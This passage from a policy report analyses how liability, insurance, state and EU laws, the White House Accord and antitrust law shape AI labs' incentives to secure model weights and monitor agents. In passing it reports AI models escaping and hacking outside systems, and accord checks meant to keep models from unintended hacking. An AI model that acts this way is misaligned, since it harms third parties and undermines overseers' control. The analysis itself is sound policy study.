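| OpenAI shortens its tests, reported April 2025 | More efficient testing | According to the Financial Times' reporting, but not the company |
| OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | Possible critical cyber capabilities | No |
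| Anthropic keeps Model 2 internal, August 2026 | Routine research | No |

A company may cite competition because it sounds better than saying a safeguard was too expensive, and former employees may have grievances. Anthropic's explanation is still fairly strong evidence, because the company had promoted its policy as the start of a "race to the top" and had to admit that part of the plan had failed. The plan did have some success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, but they did so when most of the burden of following them was still in the future.

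## Laws, agreements, liability and insurance that could change the incentive

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all take competitors' behaviour into account, so stronger protection may depend on costs or rules that apply to every lab at once. Governments and courts can impose these in several ways, each of which corrects a different failure. For example, a law that makes labs publish their security practices helps customers compare labs, but doesn't make any lab pay for third parties' losses.

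### Making labs pay for harm to others

Liability is a legal duty to compensate people for harm, and in theory it removes the externality. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the ideal case, in which firms are rational and fully informed and courts work perfectly. Each firm then takes precautions until the next one would cost more than it would save society as a whole. Under these conditions, the lab in the earlier Gordon-Loeb example would spend $6.07 billion instead of $1.24 billion.

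If a criminal gang used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital could win an ordinary negligence claim against the lab only by showing that the gang used that lab's model, that the lab's carelessness let a thief take it, and that the attack would have failed without it. The gang could have used another model, and the gang and the lab would hold most of the evidence. A court might also hold the thief responsible rather than the lab. Strict liability, under which a lab pays even if it wasn't careless, would relieve the hospital of only part of this burden of proof.

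Proof is much easier when a lab's own agents cause the harm. Hugging Face reconstructed thousands of events from its July break-in, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. We therefore expect liability to improve the monitoring of agents more than the security of weights.

A firm is "judgment-proof" if the damage it might cause is larger than its assets. Suppose a catastrophe would cost outsiders $1 trillion, and a lab could pay at most $200 billion before going bankrupt. Suppose also that a safeguard costing $3 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would save outsiders an average of $10 billion a year, so it would be worth buying for society. But it would cut the lab's expected compensation payments by only $2 billion a year, so the lab wouldn't buy it to reduce liability alone. If victims could prove their case only half the time,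 the lab would save only $1 billion a year.

On paper, the leading labs are now rich enough to pay for quite large disasters. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But that valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and a lab that had just helped cause a catastrophe would be worth far less. A startup with a dangerous model and few assets is also more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes.

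There is little direct evidence on how labs respond to liability for stolen weights. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, so victims have had no occasion to sue over one.

### What insurance could add

Insurance can make a firm less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counteract it by charging careful firms less, making firms pay part of each loss, inspecting safeguards and refusing to cover firms that lack them. They can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

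In the example above, suppose a law required the lab to carry $200 billion of cover in addition to its own assets. The safeguard would then save the lab $4 billion a year, half from the lower risk to its assets and half from a lower premium. The lab would buy it, because it costs $3 billion. This works only if the insurer checks that the safeguard is in place and adjusts the premium. If the insurer charged every lab the same premium, the safeguard would save the lab only $2 billion, and the lab still wouldn't buy it.

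*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out a two-step test of whether insurance will reduce harm overall:

1. Something must already be making firms too careless, such as limited assets, a race for market share, overconfident managers or the hope of a government bailout. Otherwise insurance has little to correct.
2. Insurers must be able and willing to reduce the risk. This depends on the kind of risk, the kind of customer, the kind of insurer and how insurers compete with each other.

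According to the article, insurance is likely to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a product's users, because market discipline is weak there and people judge such risks badly. Much of the harm from stolen weights is of this kind.

Insurers have often failed at the second step. Critics cited in the article describe insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer that demanded costly security from a lab could lose the lab to a competitor that demanded less.

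For this reason, the article recommends a single specialised insurer for the major AI labs, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The law would require the labs to buy cover for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because the risk would stay with that company. Each lab in a mutual would want the others to be careful because it would help pay for their disasters. According to the article, such an insurer probably would not form without government intervention. The article also advises against a broad mandate that would provide only a little cover for each of many routine risks.

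American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Each operator buys private insurance, and all operators share the cost of an accident that exceeds it, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Rivals can therefore pool a catastrophic risk, but the effect of insurance on safety can't be separated from the effect of federal inspectors, who also supervise the plants. The pool is also far smaller than the $200 billion policy in the example, and nobody has decades of accident records from which to price insurance against the theft of an AI model.

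Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject. Trout states that the company didn't fund the research. The article also recommends a monopoly mutual, which isn't the option that would most favour a new private insurer.

### Security duties in law

Mandatory standards and disclosure address the problem that outsiders can't see how secure a firm is. In the model by Ahnert and colleagues, a publicly known minimum standard worked better than security ratings that firms chose to buy. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that cover the security of leading models, but the laws differ in how strict they are.

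| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The code asks labs to set a goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state | Publish and follow a framework that explains how the lab protects unreleased weights | Publish and follow safety protocols, much as in California |
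| Reporting | Under the code, a first report on a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days | Within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if death, injury or a catastrophe results | Within 72 hours of determining that a safety incident has occurred |
| Status | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to impose fines in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
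| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's emergency services office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

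The EU's code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The attackers named in the code are roughly those that SL3 should stop, so a lab could satisfy it without being able to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

SB 53 lets a lab choose its own level of protection, but the lab can be fined for breaking the framework it publishes. This makes it harder to claim good security without providing it. A lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it counted as material, a change like Anthropic's in May 2025, which excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard covers, would fall under this rule. But a lab can redact details to protect its security, so these frameworks can leave readers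 with much the same gaps as Anthropic's risk reports.

California's reporting rule also doesn't require a lab to report a theft as a critical safety incident if a spy copies a model and nobody is killed or injured. Labs have the least reason to prevent this kind of theft. The EU's code does ask for a report in such cases, which could slowly improve the very poor public record of thefts, but only if labs notice that their models have been copied.

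If a lab treats penalties as a cost of doing business, their size matters. Suppose a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion could save $100 million a year by skipping a legally required security programme, with a 10% chance of getting caught. A $1 million fine would cost it $100,000 on average, too little to deter it. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or $150 million on average, so the lab would do better to comply. However, a regulator might impose much less than the maximum. A public finding that the lab had misled people about its security could also cost it more than the fine.

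It is too early to say whether any of these laws has improved security. New York's law has not taken effect, and the EU has been able to fine labs for only four months.

### Federal rules that the public can't read

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary process for the government to review leading models, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The framework behind that process was still confidential in September, when a group of advocates asked the president to publish it and argued that it should be developed transparently, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The government might learn a lot from such reviews, but customers can't reward a lab for meeting the standard while it is confidential.

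The state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026). An earlier executive order opposed such laws in general, but its final text didn't mention California's law on leading AI developers (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation*, 2025).

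A federal law could be stronger than the laws it replaced. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft, has sections on transparency, audits by independent verification organisations, and whistleblower protection. Independent audits would deal with hidden quality more directly than a framework the lab writes about itself, provided the auditors can see the lab's internal systems.

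### The White House Accord

Agreements between labs address the race. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company training and deploying leading models should set up:

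1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep the model from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

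The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord allows that laws may follow but creates no legal duties itself. Gan notes that it contains no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

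These terms mainly cover what models do, and only indirectly address theft of the models. They are a response to the summer's escapes, and a lab with weak security at its data centre could still pass every audit of its models' behaviour. They also don't slow the race in Gan's model.

The board committee could still be useful. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, people inside the company knew of some of the danger, and ignorance is a weaker explanation for what followed. An internal team that reports to independent directors can take warnings to them when executives don't want to listen. But those directors also have a duty to shareholders, so a committee is better at catching mistakes than at making a company pay to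 protect outsiders.

Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board might later provide outside enforcement, but its effect on incentives would depend on whether it could inspect or punish labs.

### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A private plaintiff who wins normally receives three times the proven loss, so companies take even a modest risk of a lawsuit seriously.

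Two weeks before the accord, Amodei published an essay calling for labs to coordinate a slower pace. He wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI added that labs needn't wait for a waiver to start work on safety.

Six days later, on September 18, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies'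 public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior lab employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The plaintiffs accept that any lab is free to slow down on its own, but in models of racing, labs are reluctant to do that. The plaintiffs may struggle to show that executives who praised an idea in public had made an agreement. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even vague statements of support.

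Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. On that reading, a court would count what subscribers lose from a slowdown but ignore what everyone else gains, so antitrust law would repeat the externality.

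Most of the experts the Chamber consulted still opposed a formal exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as an excuse to limit competition. They preferred guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. Government officials have been more hostile. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

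Much useful cooperation carries less legal risk than a joint slowdown. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of cooperation: testing each other's models, reporting incidents and near-misses, sharing safety methods, pooling computing power, setting technical standards and agreeing to pause. Only the pause directly reduces what labs offer customers. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room to cooperate than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

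Cooperation on security should be among the easiest kinds to defend under antitrust law. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that the law shouldn't stop companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats. A lab that catches an applicant with a false identity loses nothing by warning the others. Labs could also jointly tell chipmakers what SL5 requires, which would spread the cost of a protection that all of them may need. Such cooperation would raise the level of security that labs could afford during a race, though it wouldn't slow the race.

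### Protection that only a state can provide

Stronger incentives alone probably wouldn't get a lab to SL5, which RAND expected to require government help. A government can warn labs about threats based on classified intelligence, vet people with sensitive access, and provide guarded sites built to government standards.

The US government has already accepted in principle that it should help AI developers with security. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies work with developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also proposed standards for high-security data centres, but these were for military and intelligence use. The plan made more than 100 recommendations, according to Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), so including this help in the plan is weak evidence that the government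 has provided it. Brianna Rosen was still calling for such help in December 2026.

The June executive order also created a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find and fix software flaws. The clearinghouse suits shared code, such as the image software in the Hacktron break-in.

Free government help could lead labs to spend less of their own money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that an expected government rescue can cause. A government could limit this by helping only labs that have already put the ordinary SL3 measures in place. This condition would also provide evidence about labs' motives, because a lab that wanted the help but refused to delete stray copies of its weights could not easily blame technical difficulty.

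Government help isn't a guarantee either, as the theft from the Office of Personnel Management showed.

### Objections and replies

**Labs may comply without becoming safer.** A security team that spends its time on paperwork has less time to find intruders, and an insurer or regulator may reward the paperwork because it is easy to check. Inspectors should instead test whether the security works. They can hire people to break in, search for forgotten copies of the weights, or send a forbidden question through a contractor's account. This last test would have exposed Anthropic's missing biological filters.

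**Rules may protect large companies from competition.** RAND's minimum SL3 team of two dozen people would cost about $12 million a year at $500,000 each, which is trivial for OpenAI but possibly ruinous for a startup. Confidential rules hurt small firms most, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports their complaints about the federal framework. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Lawmakers can publish the rules and exempt small firms, as California does by applying its framework duty only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But an exempt firm could still have a dangerous model that thieves want to steal. Tying the duties to a model's abilities, and subsidising small firms that have to meet them, would leave fewer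 gaps.

**Security rules may slow research and help foreign rivals.** If American labs were six months ahead of foreign labs and new rules slowed their research by 10%, they would lose a little over a month of their lead each year. A single theft of weights and research secrets could eliminate most of the lead at once. The rules are therefore worthwhile if they prevent enough thefts, which is more plausible for limits on access to the best models than for restrictions on every researcher's conversations.

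**A government that protects labs may end up controlling them.** Officials who vet a lab's staff and guard its buildings could use that position to punish a company that refused military work, or to keep a powerful model for themselves. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and congressional overrides whenever the government tries to restrict a model. Such checks would reduce the danger of abuse while letting the government keep helping with security. Leaving the labs alone also makes them less accountable. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the antitrust case, objects to safety that depends on "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful technology companies. The public largely depends on such an agreement under the White House Accord, whose audits are unpublished.
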